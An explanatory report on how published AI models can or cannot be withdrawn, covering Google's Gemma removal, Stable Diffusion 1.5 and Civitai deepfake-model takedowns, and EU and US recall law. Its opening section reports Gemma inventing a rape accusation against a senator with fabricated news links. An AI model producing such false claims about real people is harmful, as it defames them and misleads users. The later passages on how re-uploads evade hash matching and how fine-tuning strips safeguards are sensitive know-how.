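The website was AI Studio, where developers try out Google's models in a chat window. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, first criticised Gemma at a Senate hearing on 29 October, over a false story about her and the activist Robby Starbuck. In a letter to Google's chief executive dated 30 October, Blackburn (2025) described a second example, which she had learned of after the hearing. She wrote that when Gemma was asked whether she had ever been accused of rape, it invented a story about a state trooper and a 1987 election campaign, with links to news articles that did not exist. No one had made such an accusation, and the campaign was in 1998.

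Blackburn asked Google to remove the defamatory material from Gemma, stop the model from producing anything similar and reply by 6 November. Fox News published the story on Friday 31 October (Miller, 2025, *Senate Republican demands Google shut down AI model over false rape allegation*). Google announced Gemma's removal from AI Studio late that day, according to Whitwam (2025), *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*. TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model after a U.S. Senator's encounter* dates the announcement 1 November, probably because of time zones.

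Google decided quickly but took only a small step. Gemma was available both as a hosted model and as downloadable weights, and Google removed only the website access to the hosted model. Because the API ran on Google's own servers, Google could have shut that down too or put a safety classifier in front of it. It could not withdraw or patch the copies people had already downloaded.

### Google's explanation and the senator's reply

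Google did not address the letter directly in its announcement, as Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) notes. According to VentureBeat, Google wrote that AI Studio was a tool for developers, that other people had been using Gemma there to ask factual questions, and that it was ending access "to prevent this confusion". Google thus attributed the problem to who was using the model. AI Studio required users to declare that they were developers, but evidently that had not kept other people out.

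Karan Bhatia, Google's vice president of government affairs, replied to Blackburn on 6 November in a letter quoted in Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (2025). He called the false answers a technical problem common to all large language models and denied political bias. He wrote that anyone could check this by putting a different politician's name in the question.

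Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, supports Google on this point in *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google's AI* (2025). He reports that the model gave nearly identical answers about several Democratic senators, and that only the smallest Gemma 3 model, with one billion weights, gave the false answer about Blackburn. Castro does not say how many times he asked each model, and a model can answer the same question differently each time. If he is right, Google is innocent of bias, but the fault is wider than Blackburn thought because the model would falsely accuse politicians of either party.

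In a second letter, dated 19 November, Blackburn pointed out that developers had already copied the weights into hundreds of applications, and concluded that the model "has not been contained". She also wrote that Gemini, Google's main consumer model, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question. She took this as proof that Google knew how to prevent the fault and had released Gemma without the necessary safeguards.

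She was right about containment. The comparison with Gemini is less convincing, because Gemini is much larger and Google can put filters around it, whereas a model with one billion weights can store few facts about individual people. But before release, Google could have trained the small model to decline questions about crimes by named people, or published only the larger sizes, options that were mostly unavailable afterwards.

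Google later brought Gemma back to AI Studio. It released a new generation, Gemma 4, on 2 April 2026, 153 days after the removal, and offered the two largest sizes there at launch, according to its launch post, *Gemma 4*. It directed people who wanted to try the two smaller ones to a separate app. That division makes sense if small models are the most likely to invent accusations, although Google did not give this as its reason. The post covers reasoning, coding and speed, but not false claims about people.

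### Why nobody can recall published weights

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concluded that once weights are public, there is no way to roll back all copies or ensure that they all receive safety updates. A host can refuse any request sent to its own servers, but it cannot control how people use copies they have downloaded.

The downloaded copy is a file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the file and some free software can get the same kind of answers from it that Google's own copy gives. The file can be as small as 2 gigabytes for a model with one billion weights stored at two bytes each, which a 100-megabit home connection can download in under three minutes. Further copies made from that file work as well as the original.

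A downloaded copy can run offline. Google advertises that the smaller Gemma 4 models run "completely offline" on phones and on the Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card. When a model runs offline, Google never receives the user's question and so cannot block it.

Running the copy also needs no permission, whereas API customers usually need a key, which the host can cancel. A licence for published weights sets out what people may legally do with them, but the model runs whether or not the user accepts or follows it.

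Finally, Google cannot see who has a downloaded copy, which version it is, or what people ask it. Download counts are a poor measure of use. Blackburn cited more than 200 million downloads, but Castro notes that this figure covers every version and size of Gemma. One developer may download the same model many times, and one download may supply an app with a million users, so the number of people affected could be lower or higher than the count.

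In his own lawsuit against Google, Starbuck alleges that the company's AI told him it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, according to Reason's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026). Google argues that the figure is unreliable because Starbuck's whole case is that the AI makes things up. A Delaware judge let the suit proceed in July 2026, at a stage where the facts Starbuck alleged only had to be conceivable. A company's logs might settle how many people saw a false statement from a hosted model, but the publisher has no logs to check for downloaded copies.

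A publisher could still disable a model remotely if it supplied the model inside software that contacts a server before running. But the publisher would then have to hide the weights from the user, so the model would no longer be open-weight.

### What a publisher can still do

A publisher can respond to a fault after release in several ways, but none of them reaches existing copies unless other people cooperate.

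| Step | What it can reach | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove its own page | People who would have got the model there | Existing copies and other websites |
| Publish a corrected version | People who choose to switch to it | People who never hear of it or prefer the old version |
| Warn users | Developers who follow the publisher's news | People using an app without knowing which model it contains |
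| End a licence | Known users who obey the law, if the licence allows it | Unknown users and people who ignore the licence |
| Ask hosts to remove copies | New downloads from the largest sites | Private copies and new uploads |

Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio was narrower than the first step, because Google left the download pages up. It was probably still worthwhile, because the people most likely to believe a false answer want a quick fact and don't know how unreliable a small model is. A chat window is the easiest way for them to use one, and few would install software to run the weights themselves.

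Google's announcement also served as a warning not to rely on Gemma for facts. A developer who read it could have blocked questions about named people in an app built on Gemma, but the app's customers would have had no reason to think the warning applied to them.

Ending the licence would have achieved little. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the generations before Gemma 4, let Google terminate the agreement with a user who has broken its terms, and that user must then delete every copy and derivative. Someone who has kept to the terms can go on using the model, however faulty it is. Google also reserves the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", use that it reasonably believes breaks the terms, but it can only do so remotely on computers that it controls or can contact. A March 2025 copy of the terms includes the same clause.

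Google has since given up even these powers for its newest models by releasing Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that grants irrevocable copyright permission. A companion post, Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), presents this as a benefit to developers, who no longer have to deal with "prescriptive terms of service". Google lost little practical control over individuals with copies at home, but it may have lost some over large businesses, which tend to obey licences.

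Asking hosts to remove Gemma would have affected more people. Google's launch post for Gemma 4 directs people to Hugging Face, Kaggle and Ollama for the weights. If all three removed a model, most newcomers would probably not find it. But existing users could upload it again, as happened with the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5. Hosts would also have to decide what to do about derivatives, and Google counted more than 100,000 variants of Gemma by April 2026.

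### How a corrected version spreads

In July 2026 Google published corrections to Gemma 4 that reduced the number of answers that broke off early and fixed faults in how the model used other software, according to The Decoder's *Gemma 4 gets a stealth update that fixes tool calling bugs*. The corrections were unrelated to false accusations, but they show what has to happen before a repair reaches a published model's users.

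Instead of Google's own files, many people download versions that somebody else has converted to run on ordinary computers, and that person has to add each correction. One converter, danielhanchen (2026), added an official update to one size of Gemma 4 on 17 July. The log for another size shows that danielhanchen added what looks like the same update on 24 July. Users then had to download the new files themselves.

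This update changed the chat template, the format that software uses to present a conversation to the model. A Hugging Face forum thread, *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, explains that the template inside a model's file and the one a host supplies are separate and can differ. Someone could therefore download a corrected file and still run the model with a faulty template.

Google kept the name "Gemma 4" for the update, which made it harder to follow. According to The Decoder, users objected and wanted a name like "Gemma 4.1". An unchanged name suits a hosted alias, but two people who downloaded the weights can both have "Gemma 4" when only one has the repair. To find out whether an app still had a dangerous fault, a developer would need to compare the files.

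### How much it matters that release is irreversible

People who want tighter control of open weights stress that a publisher has to decide whether to release a model before anyone knows all its faults. Gemma 3 came out in March 2025, more than seven months before Blackburn's letter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls open-weight releases irreversible, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the risks spread across borders, making misuse a shared international problem. The Consensus recommends research into tracing harmful models already in circulation, since prevention will sometimes fail.

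Safeguards trained into a model are only a partial answer. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, recent research generally finds that further training by someone who has the weights often removes these safeguards. This weakness matters most for deliberate misuse. Someone innocently asking about a senator has no reason to remove a safeguard, so even a fragile one would have prevented most of the harm Blackburn complained about.

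The main reply is that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that from tools people already have. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act if necessary. Castro makes a similar case about Gemma, arguing that small models in general make confident mistakes, that developers mostly use them for jobs such as customer service, and that shutting down Google's models would do almost nothing to protect the public.

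How much risk Gemma added depends on what the person would have used instead. Someone who wanted to spread a lie about Blackburn could have written it without a model, so Gemma added almost nothing. Someone who used Gemma instead of another small model was probably not much worse off either. But someone who sincerely wanted an answer might otherwise have asked Gemini or used a search engine, and Gemma was clearly worse than those. Castro's argument therefore works well for malicious users and developers, but less well for the confused members of the public whom Google cited as its reason for removing Gemma.

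Judging the marginal risk of each release separately can also mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can add up. Suppose ten developers, one after another, each publish a model that raises the existing risk by 5%. No single release looks alarming, but together they raise the risk by 63%. Bhatia's defence has a similar weakness. If every publisher can excuse false accusations because other models produce them too, none has much reason to be the first to improve.

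Supporters of open weights also argue that outsiders can find and repair faults without waiting for the publisher, and Gemma offers some evidence for this. After Google closed the AI Studio page, anyone could still download Gemma in its different sizes and test Castro's findings, which would have been impossible if the model had been available only through AI Studio. Google credited "community feedback and contributions" for its July 2026 corrections, in a post quoted in the developer forum thread *Accidental change?*. A user had also proposed a repair for a fault that made Gemma 4 lose track of its earlier reasoning, in *fix* on the model's Hugging Face download page.

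Those were formatting faults, which are easy to describe and test. A tendency to invent crimes is much harder to repair because it could affect any of millions of names. An outsider could connect the model to a reliable source of facts, or train it to decline questions about whether someone committed a crime, but the fix would still reach only people who chose to install it. Few volunteers are likely to work on the smallest model in an old generation when newer ones are free.

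Downloadable models also protect the users who depend on them from losing access. People working with Gemma in AI Studio lost it on a Friday night without notice, and Google did not tell VentureBeat whether their projects would survive. VentureBeat advised saving work before a company removes a model, and pointed out that only people with a local copy are safe from such decisions. In July 2026 some users of Google's hosted Gemma ran into a new limit, which one wrote in *Accidental change?* was so low that a second message exceeded it. The limit did not affect downloaded copies. Customers of Anthropic's Fable 5 had no such protection when a government order cut off their access for 19 days.

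This protection is valuable, but it blocks justified withdrawals just as effectively as unjustified ones. A company that had built a customer chatbot on the one-billion-weight Gemma could have kept running it after 31 October. That was a good outcome if the chatbot only answered questions about deliveries. But if it also answered questions about named people, Google could not have stopped it, and anyone it falsely accused would have had to find the company and persuade it to act.

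## Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the Civitai removals, 2024 to 2025

Google left the Gemma weights available to download, but two other companies removed published image models. In August 2024, Runway removed its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5. After a ban in May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. In both cases, copies kept circulating on Hugging Face, the main public host of open-weight models.

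### Abuse images in the training data

Runway created Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Stability AI paid for the computing power to train it, according to the IEEE Spectrum opinion article *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). The nonprofit LAION had compiled the source of the training images, LAION-5B, a public index of links to billions of captioned images.

Thiel (2023) reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the index included links to images of child sexual abuse. His team mainly compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse material, so its members did not have to view them, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. The team found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them,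 according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

It is uncertain how much these images changed what the model could produce. According to the Stanford report, quoted in 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse*, a model might be able to generate abuse material without them by combining other things it has learned. The report still says the images probably had some influence, and that repeated copies of one image could reinforce the likeness of a particular victim. The IEEE Spectrum article argues that even harmless use of the model wrongs the children in its training images.

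LAION took its datasets offline just before the report's release, according to Fortune (2023). Eight months later, on 30 August 2024, it published a cleaned version without 2,236 suspect links, many of which were probably already dead. The new version helps developers train future models, but it does not change the weights of models already trained on the old one. Thiel praised LAION's work and called for withdrawing "tainted models" that could still produce abuse imagery, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

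### Runway's "planned deprecation"

Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, 253 days after the Stanford report. The next day it called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained".

The timing suggests that outside pressure contributed to the removal. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway days earlier why the model was still public. Hugging Face told IEEE Spectrum that it had not taken the model down itself. Runway's explanation could also be true, since the model was old and Stability AI had released later versions, which it said it had trained on filtered data.

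Runway's choice of words probably weakened the removal. When a publisher deprecates a model, users learn that it is out of date and will get no more support, but not that it may be dangerous or that they should delete their copies. Hosts also have less reason to refuse new uploads of a model that its publisher has merely stopped maintaining.

Users had downloaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face more than six million times in the previous month, more than any other image generator on the site. It also remained on Civitai, along with hundreds of derivatives. Civitai told IEEE Spectrum that it did not know what data the model was trained on and would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse.

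### How copies took the original's place

Programs often download a model automatically from a fixed address. When Runway's page disappeared, any program that relied on it and had no saved copy would have failed. To fix the program, someone only had to replace the address with that of another copy.

Users began telling each other to use another source. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*, muhammad-mujtaba-ai told people using a dependent add-on to do so because Runway's page was gone. On 29 September 2024, CaioXapelaum (2024), in *Update SD1.5 code samples as runawayml/stable-diffusion-v-1-5 is deprecated*, proposed a two-line change to the sample code for Hyper-SD, an add-on from the Chinese company ByteDance.

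Download records are better evidence that software switched to the copies. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) ranked models uploaded to Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025 by downloads. Two re-uploads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 were in the top ten, with 2.4% and 1.1% of those models' downloads. Together they had more downloads than the top-ranked model, the language model DeepSeek-R1, which had 2.8%.

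Many of those downloads may have come from automated programs rather than people making pictures. The records also leave out models that are no longer public, including Runway's own page, so they cannot show whether total use fell after the removal. But they show that a model withdrawn by its publisher could be among the host's most popular new entries within a year.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

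Civitai was a much bigger target than a single page, with about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month by November 2024, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). On 7 May 2025, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt reported in *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* that people could download nearly 35,000 models for making images of identifiable individuals from one popular platform. Their study, *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), found that about 80% of such models on Civitai were small add-ons that work only alongside a larger image model. These add-ons used LoRA, the method behind Apple's adapters.

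Later that month Civitai banned all models designed to reproduce a real person's likeness. It cited pressure from payment processors and new rules in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow to the Nonconsensual*. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, who had been collecting data from the site, later found that it had deleted at least 50,000 models. That is more than the Oxford total, probably because the Oxford count relied on a "celebrity" label that some models lacked.

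Civitai told uploaders they would have "a short period of time" before their models disappeared. Some users had already begun saving copies earlier in May, when the company first signalled that its rules would change. In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had put more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, under generic names that did not identify the people depicted. That is roughly a tenth of the number deleted. The true share may be higher, because the count covers only copies the reporter found on one site.

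Advance notice usually protects customers from a sudden loss, as it would have for people who relied on GPT-4o, but Civitai's notice gave users time to save the models it wanted out of circulation. A host could avoid this by blocking downloads first and then letting each uploader appeal.

### Identifying a renamed file

The Zurich researchers gave 404 Media a spreadsheet listing each deleted model's name, old Civitai address and SHA-256 hash. The reporter used it to identify the re-uploads.

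SHA-256 converts any file into a 256-bit number, called a hash, which is usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, regardless of its name or location. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, so two different files will practically never share one by chance. If a file on Hugging Face has the same hash as a file that Civitai deleted, it is the same model, even if it is now listed as a test.

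A host could check all its existing files and new uploads against such a list without running the models or looking at any images. This works well against archivists, who generally want to keep an exact copy.

The method fails if the file has changed at all, because altering even a single character produces an unrelated SHA-256 hash. If someone compresses a model or saves it in another format, the new file can generate almost the same images but will no longer match the list. Derivatives of a listed model and new models of the same person won't match either.

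Image-matching tools such as PhotoDNA, which the Stanford team used, can still match a picture after small changes because they give similar pictures similar fingerprints. An equivalent tool for models would have to compare the models' weights or the images the models produce. It would catch more altered copies but also make mistakes, so the host would need people to review the matches.

### What Hugging Face did next

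Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media's questions. The models were still up more than a week after 404 Media's article, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn of teenage*. Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models it had reviewed. By 24 July 2025 the company had removed only some of them, and it had not banned the users who had uploaded the most.

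The company told Transformer that its team was always working to find content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report any they knew of. It did not say whether it was searching for these models itself. Its rules banned sexual content made without consent but did not explicitly ban models of real people. One could argue that the rules allowed a model with an innocuous name, but this was harder to argue for the models Transformer described, because their file names were openly pornographic.

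Removing models by address is slow, because each report covers one page and an identical file may be on another. With the Zurich list, Hugging Face could have found every exact copy of a deleted model in one search. It would still have had to decide which models broke its rules, since someone might want a model of a politician for satire.

A year later Hugging Face still had few safeguards against sexual deepfakes. The nonprofit AI Forensics found in mid-2026 that only 3% of the Hugging Face apps it audited checked the images they produced, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Those apps run on Hugging Face's own service, where the company has far more control than it has over downloaded files.

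### Why correcting a base model leaves its derivatives alone

If Runway had published a corrected Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of removing the page, models that other people had already made from the original would have stayed the same, because each derivative is a separate file. A fine-tune on a company's servers would also stay the same, but the host can shut it down. With open weights, the maker of each derivative has to decide whether to add the correction.

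| Derivative | What the file holds | What its maker must do after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | A full set of changed weights | Train again from the corrected model |
| LoRA add-on | A small adjustment to someone else's weights | Train and test a new add-on for the corrected model |
| Compressed copy | The same weights, stored less precisely | Compress the corrected model |
| Merge | A mixture of two or more models' weights | Mix again, using the corrected model |

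An add-on to an image model needs the base model to work, but anyone who has downloaded the old base can keep using the two together after the base is updated or withdrawn. Apple's phones, by contrast, load an adapter only if it matches the installed model.

Merging can also dilute a correction. An even average of a flawed model W and another model V has weights ½W + ½V. If the publisher corrects W by adding a change c, and the maker of the merge then redoes it, the new weights are ½W + ½V + ½c. The new merge includes only half of the correction, which may not be enough to remove the fault.

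Corrections are even less likely to reach models at the end of a long chain of derivatives. If a model is four steps from the original and each maker along the way has a 50% chance of rebuilding, the correction has a 1 in 16 chance of reaching it. The 50% is a made-up figure and probably too high, since many people who upload a derivative never return to it.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

There are many of these chains. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models and traced which ones came from which. One IBM language model had 146 descendants, in a family that spanned five generations. Other developers had made 18 models directly from IBM's, but only two of those had descendants of their own. The longest chains in the data ran to nearly 40 generations.

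Most model families are much shallower. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) examined 109,211 models and found that most were originals with no descendants or belonged to a family one or two generations deep. But 161 base models accounted for about 90% of the total. A flaw in one of these could pass to hundreds of other models or more.

Warnings about a model may be less likely than its flaws to carry over to derivatives. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's. In about 15% of the parent-and-child pairs they studied, the licence had changed, often to a more permissive one. Google's older Gemma licence required people to pass on its terms, but when a derivative had a different licence, that licence usually had no such requirement. A safety notice on the original model's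 page could easily disappear in the same way.

The number of derivatives is a poor measure of how many people use them. Longpre and colleagues estimate that 7% of downloads go to models at least two rounds of modification away from an original. If so, a publisher that persuaded the makers of first-round derivatives to update would reach most users. Three of those makers, which mostly repackage other developers' models, accounted for over 22% of downloads in the most recent year, so a correction they adopted would spread quickly.

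The 7% is a rough estimate. Longpre and colleagues based it on 2,875 of the most popular models, which made up about half of all downloads and whose origins they had checked by hand. Less popular models may well be further from an original on average. The study also gives separate shares of 7%, 5% and 4% for three kinds of second-round change. These shares are consistent with a total of 7% only if many models underwent more than one kind.

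Download counts are an imperfect measure of use here, as they were for Gemma. *The ATOM Report* (2026) notes that automated tests and bots inflate them, especially for small models, but found that the other available measures followed similar trends.

The family trees have a different gap, because Laufer and colleagues could count only relationships that uploaders had declared. Someone hiding a banned model behind a generic name has no reason to declare its origin, so the trees are likely to miss many of the derivatives a host would most want to find.

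### What removal still achieves

Removing a model can still keep it from people who are not looking hard for it. Before the ban, any of Civitai's millions of visitors could come across a model of a celebrity while browsing. The copies on Hugging Face had generic names, which hid them from moderators but also kept casual users from finding them by searching for the celebrity. Removing Stable Diffusion 1.5 probably reduced casual access much less, because its copies were easy enough to find that they became some of the most downloaded models on the site.

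The ban probably had the most effect on people with only a passing interest. *Deepfakes on Demand* found that almost half of the Civitai users who had uploaded a model of a real person had uploaded just one, while a single user had uploaded 975. People who uploaded one model may not bother to find another site, but such prolific uploaders almost certainly will. Hundreds of people joined the effort to save the deleted models.

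The ban may also have prevented new models. In December 2024 users added almost 2,400 models of real people to Civitai. At that rate they would have added about 29,000 in a year, nearly six times the number of copies that 404 Media found. Because a model that was never made cannot be restored, the ban may have helped people not yet depicted on the site more than those who already were. Civitai also let users pay others to make models and images, and Ghosh and colleagues found 323 such requests for depictions of real people. The ban should have ended these requests on Civitai, but their data stop in January 2025, before it took effect.

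Some of this activity will have moved elsewhere, and no study has measured how much. 404 Media predicted only that the ban would hamper the making of such images "at least temporarily". By January 2026, people could get similar results from Grok by uploading a photograph, without downloading a model.

Removal also takes models away from people who were doing nothing wrong. Runway's removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 inconvenienced anyone who used it for ordinary pictures, and Civitai's deletions included models of Vladimir Putin that people could have used for satire. The loss of Stable Diffusion 1.5 seems small because other image models were available. A narrower ban on Civitai would have required the company to judge what each user intended.

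Removal can also clarify who is responsible for later distribution, because anyone who uploads the model again has made a separate choice to do so. In July 2025, according to Transformer, neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had explicitly banned distributing tools for making sexual deepfakes, so re-uploading one was not necessarily illegal. But a host that has received a list of banned files can no longer claim that it did not know about them. Although Runway gave hosts no such list and no safety reason to refuse copies, a publisher that withdraws a dangerous model could provide both on the day it takes down the page.

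## What the law can order a provider to withdraw

Runway and Civitai removed their models voluntarily, but in the European Union a provider can now be fined for refusing to do so. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, withdraw or recall it, and to fine a provider that refuses. The Act, a 2024 law, also covers products built on such models. Its terms work well for models that run on a provider's servers, but are hard to apply to weights that users have downloaded.

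### Withdrawal and recall

The AI Act splits what is usually called withdrawal into two measures, defined in the European Commission's online edition of *Article 3*. A withdrawal aims to stop the supply of an AI system that is still in the supply chain. A recall aims to get a system back from its deployers (mostly organisations and professionals who use it), take it out of service or disable it.

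Runway's removal of its Stable Diffusion 1.5 page resembled a withdrawal, because it did not affect existing copies. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 was closer to a recall, because it also disabled the model for existing customers.

The Act defines both terms only for AI systems, meaning working products such as chatbots. It uses the same words to describe the Commission's power over the models inside those products. They presumably mean much the same thing there, but a provider could dispute that.

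The definition of recall also leaves out private users, because someone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer. Read literally, the definition covers an office's copy of a faulty system but not a parent's talking toy bear or a hobbyist's image generator. A court might read the definition more broadly, since one of the Act's purposes is to protect health and safety.

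Both definitions depend on what a measure aims to do. A provider that seriously tried to disable every copy could therefore have carried out a recall even if many copies still worked.

### Orders to correct a faulty AI system

The Act's strictest corrective duty applies to high-risk AI systems, which include safety components in some regulated products and systems for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think that such a system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers and importers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

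This duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for safety components. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, which gives anyone repairing an old system a reason to keep the repair small.

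National authorities can already act against a risky AI system, whether or not it counts as high-risk. An authority that finds a system in breach of the EU AI Act must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most, according to the European Commission's *Article 79*. If the operator fails to comply, the authority must itself restrict or remove the system. The 15 days do not include the authority's evaluation, which has no fixed deadline.

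The authority can make such an order only if it finds a breach of the Act, so harm alone is not enough. A chatbot that flatters people or a phone that garbles headlines may not breach the Act.

### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models itself, through its AI Office. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, it can request that a provider restrict a model's supply, or withdraw or recall the model. It would normally go through earlier stages before making such a request.

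1. The AI Office holds technical talks with the provider, which the European Commission describes as its "first tool of choice".
2. If the talks are not enough, it can request documents and information, a power set out in the European Commission's *Article 91*.
3. It can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to ask for access to the weights and to the infrastructure that hosts the model.
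4. It can open a formal dialogue. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.
5. It can request restriction, withdrawal or recall.

The Commission could move faster than this. The Act requires an evaluation before the Commission requests measures against a systemic risk, but does not require one for a withdrawal or recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The formal dialogue is also optional.

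A provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, so a provider willing to risk the fine could keep a dangerous model running for weeks.

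The Commission can act faster when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety. It can then order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, after only an initial finding that the provider broke the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, this power is in procedural rules that the Commission adopted in July 2026 and that took effect on 10 August. The Act's own articles on requests and fines do not mention interim measures, so a provider might argue in court that the Commission gave itself a power that only the Parliament and Council could grant.

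The AI Office also supervises most systems whose developer made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and AI built into very large platforms, such as Grok on X. It can order a company to withdraw or recall such a system and charge a penalty for each day the company fails to comply. The daily penalty can be up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million for the same €20 billion company. At that rate, the penalties would take 219 days to reach €600 million.

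There is no public sign that the Commission has used its power to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. By early December 2026 it had held the power for only four months, and it had said it would continue its technical talks and perhaps intensify them. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as GPT-4o and Gemma 3, also have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

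### What an order could mean for each release mode

The table gives the most natural reading of the two terms for each release mode.

| Release mode | Withdrawal | Recall | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Stop offering it to new EU customers | Cut off existing EU customers | The provider, and any cloud company that runs its own copy |
| Phone feature | Stop supplying it on new phones and in updates | Disable it on phones already sold | The phone maker and, without a remote switch, each owner |
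| Published weights | Take down the provider's download page | Disable or delete existing copies | Everyone who has a copy |

A hosted model is the easiest to recall. The provider could argue that a withdrawal alone lets existing customers keep using the model, as they can when AWS closes an old model to new customers. The Commission could reply that every answer the model gives is a new supply, or avoid the argument by requesting a recall as well. Because the Act covers the EU market, the provider could block users by location. This is much easier than checking their nationality, which the US export-control directive on Fable 5 would have required.

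A recalled feature would probably still be on some phones after a 15-day deadline. If the share of phones without the update halved every two weeks, about 35% would still have the feature three weeks after the phone maker released the update, even if the maker had done everything it could. A regulator that wanted faster removal would have to require a remote switch before the phones went on sale.

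A recall of published weights would achieve the least. The Commission's request goes to the provider, but the copies are on other people's computers. The host of a re-uploaded copy is not necessarily a provider, and the Act's definition of a distributor mentions AI systems but not models. National authorities could pursue companies whose products use the model, but only one at a time and only where a product breaks the Act. Someone running a copy at home for personal use would be largely out of reach.

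The Omnibus partly acknowledges this problem in its ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers systems designed to produce such material, as well as systems that foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or others report. An explanatory passage says corrective measures must be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and mentions open-source releases.

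That passage spares publishers a duty they could not perform. But it also means a provider can have a weaker duty to correct a model because it chose a release method that gives it less control. The ban partly makes up for this by requiring safeguards before release, when the publisher still holds the only copy.

### California's vetoed shutdown rule

The EU's power begins after a model is on the market. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers prepare for a possible shutdown before they began training. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" and a written account of when they would use it. They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

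A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and every copy and derivative that the developer controlled. A company that both hosted a model and published its weights would have needed to be able to shut down the copies on its own servers, but not those on other people's computers.

Another part of the bill could have affected some of those other copies. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources of any customer renting enough computing power to train such a model. A shutdown could have stopped a downloaded copy running on those resources, but not one on a private machine.

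Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not object specifically to the shutdown rule.

### Laws that require only notice

California replaced SB 1047 with a narrower law, SB 53, and New York passed the similar RAISE Act. Both require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Neither requires a developer to withdraw a model after reporting an incident. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which providers of the most capable models can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, also sets reporting deadlines.

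| Rules | Deadline for reporting | In effect from |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; 15 days for other critical safety incidents | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
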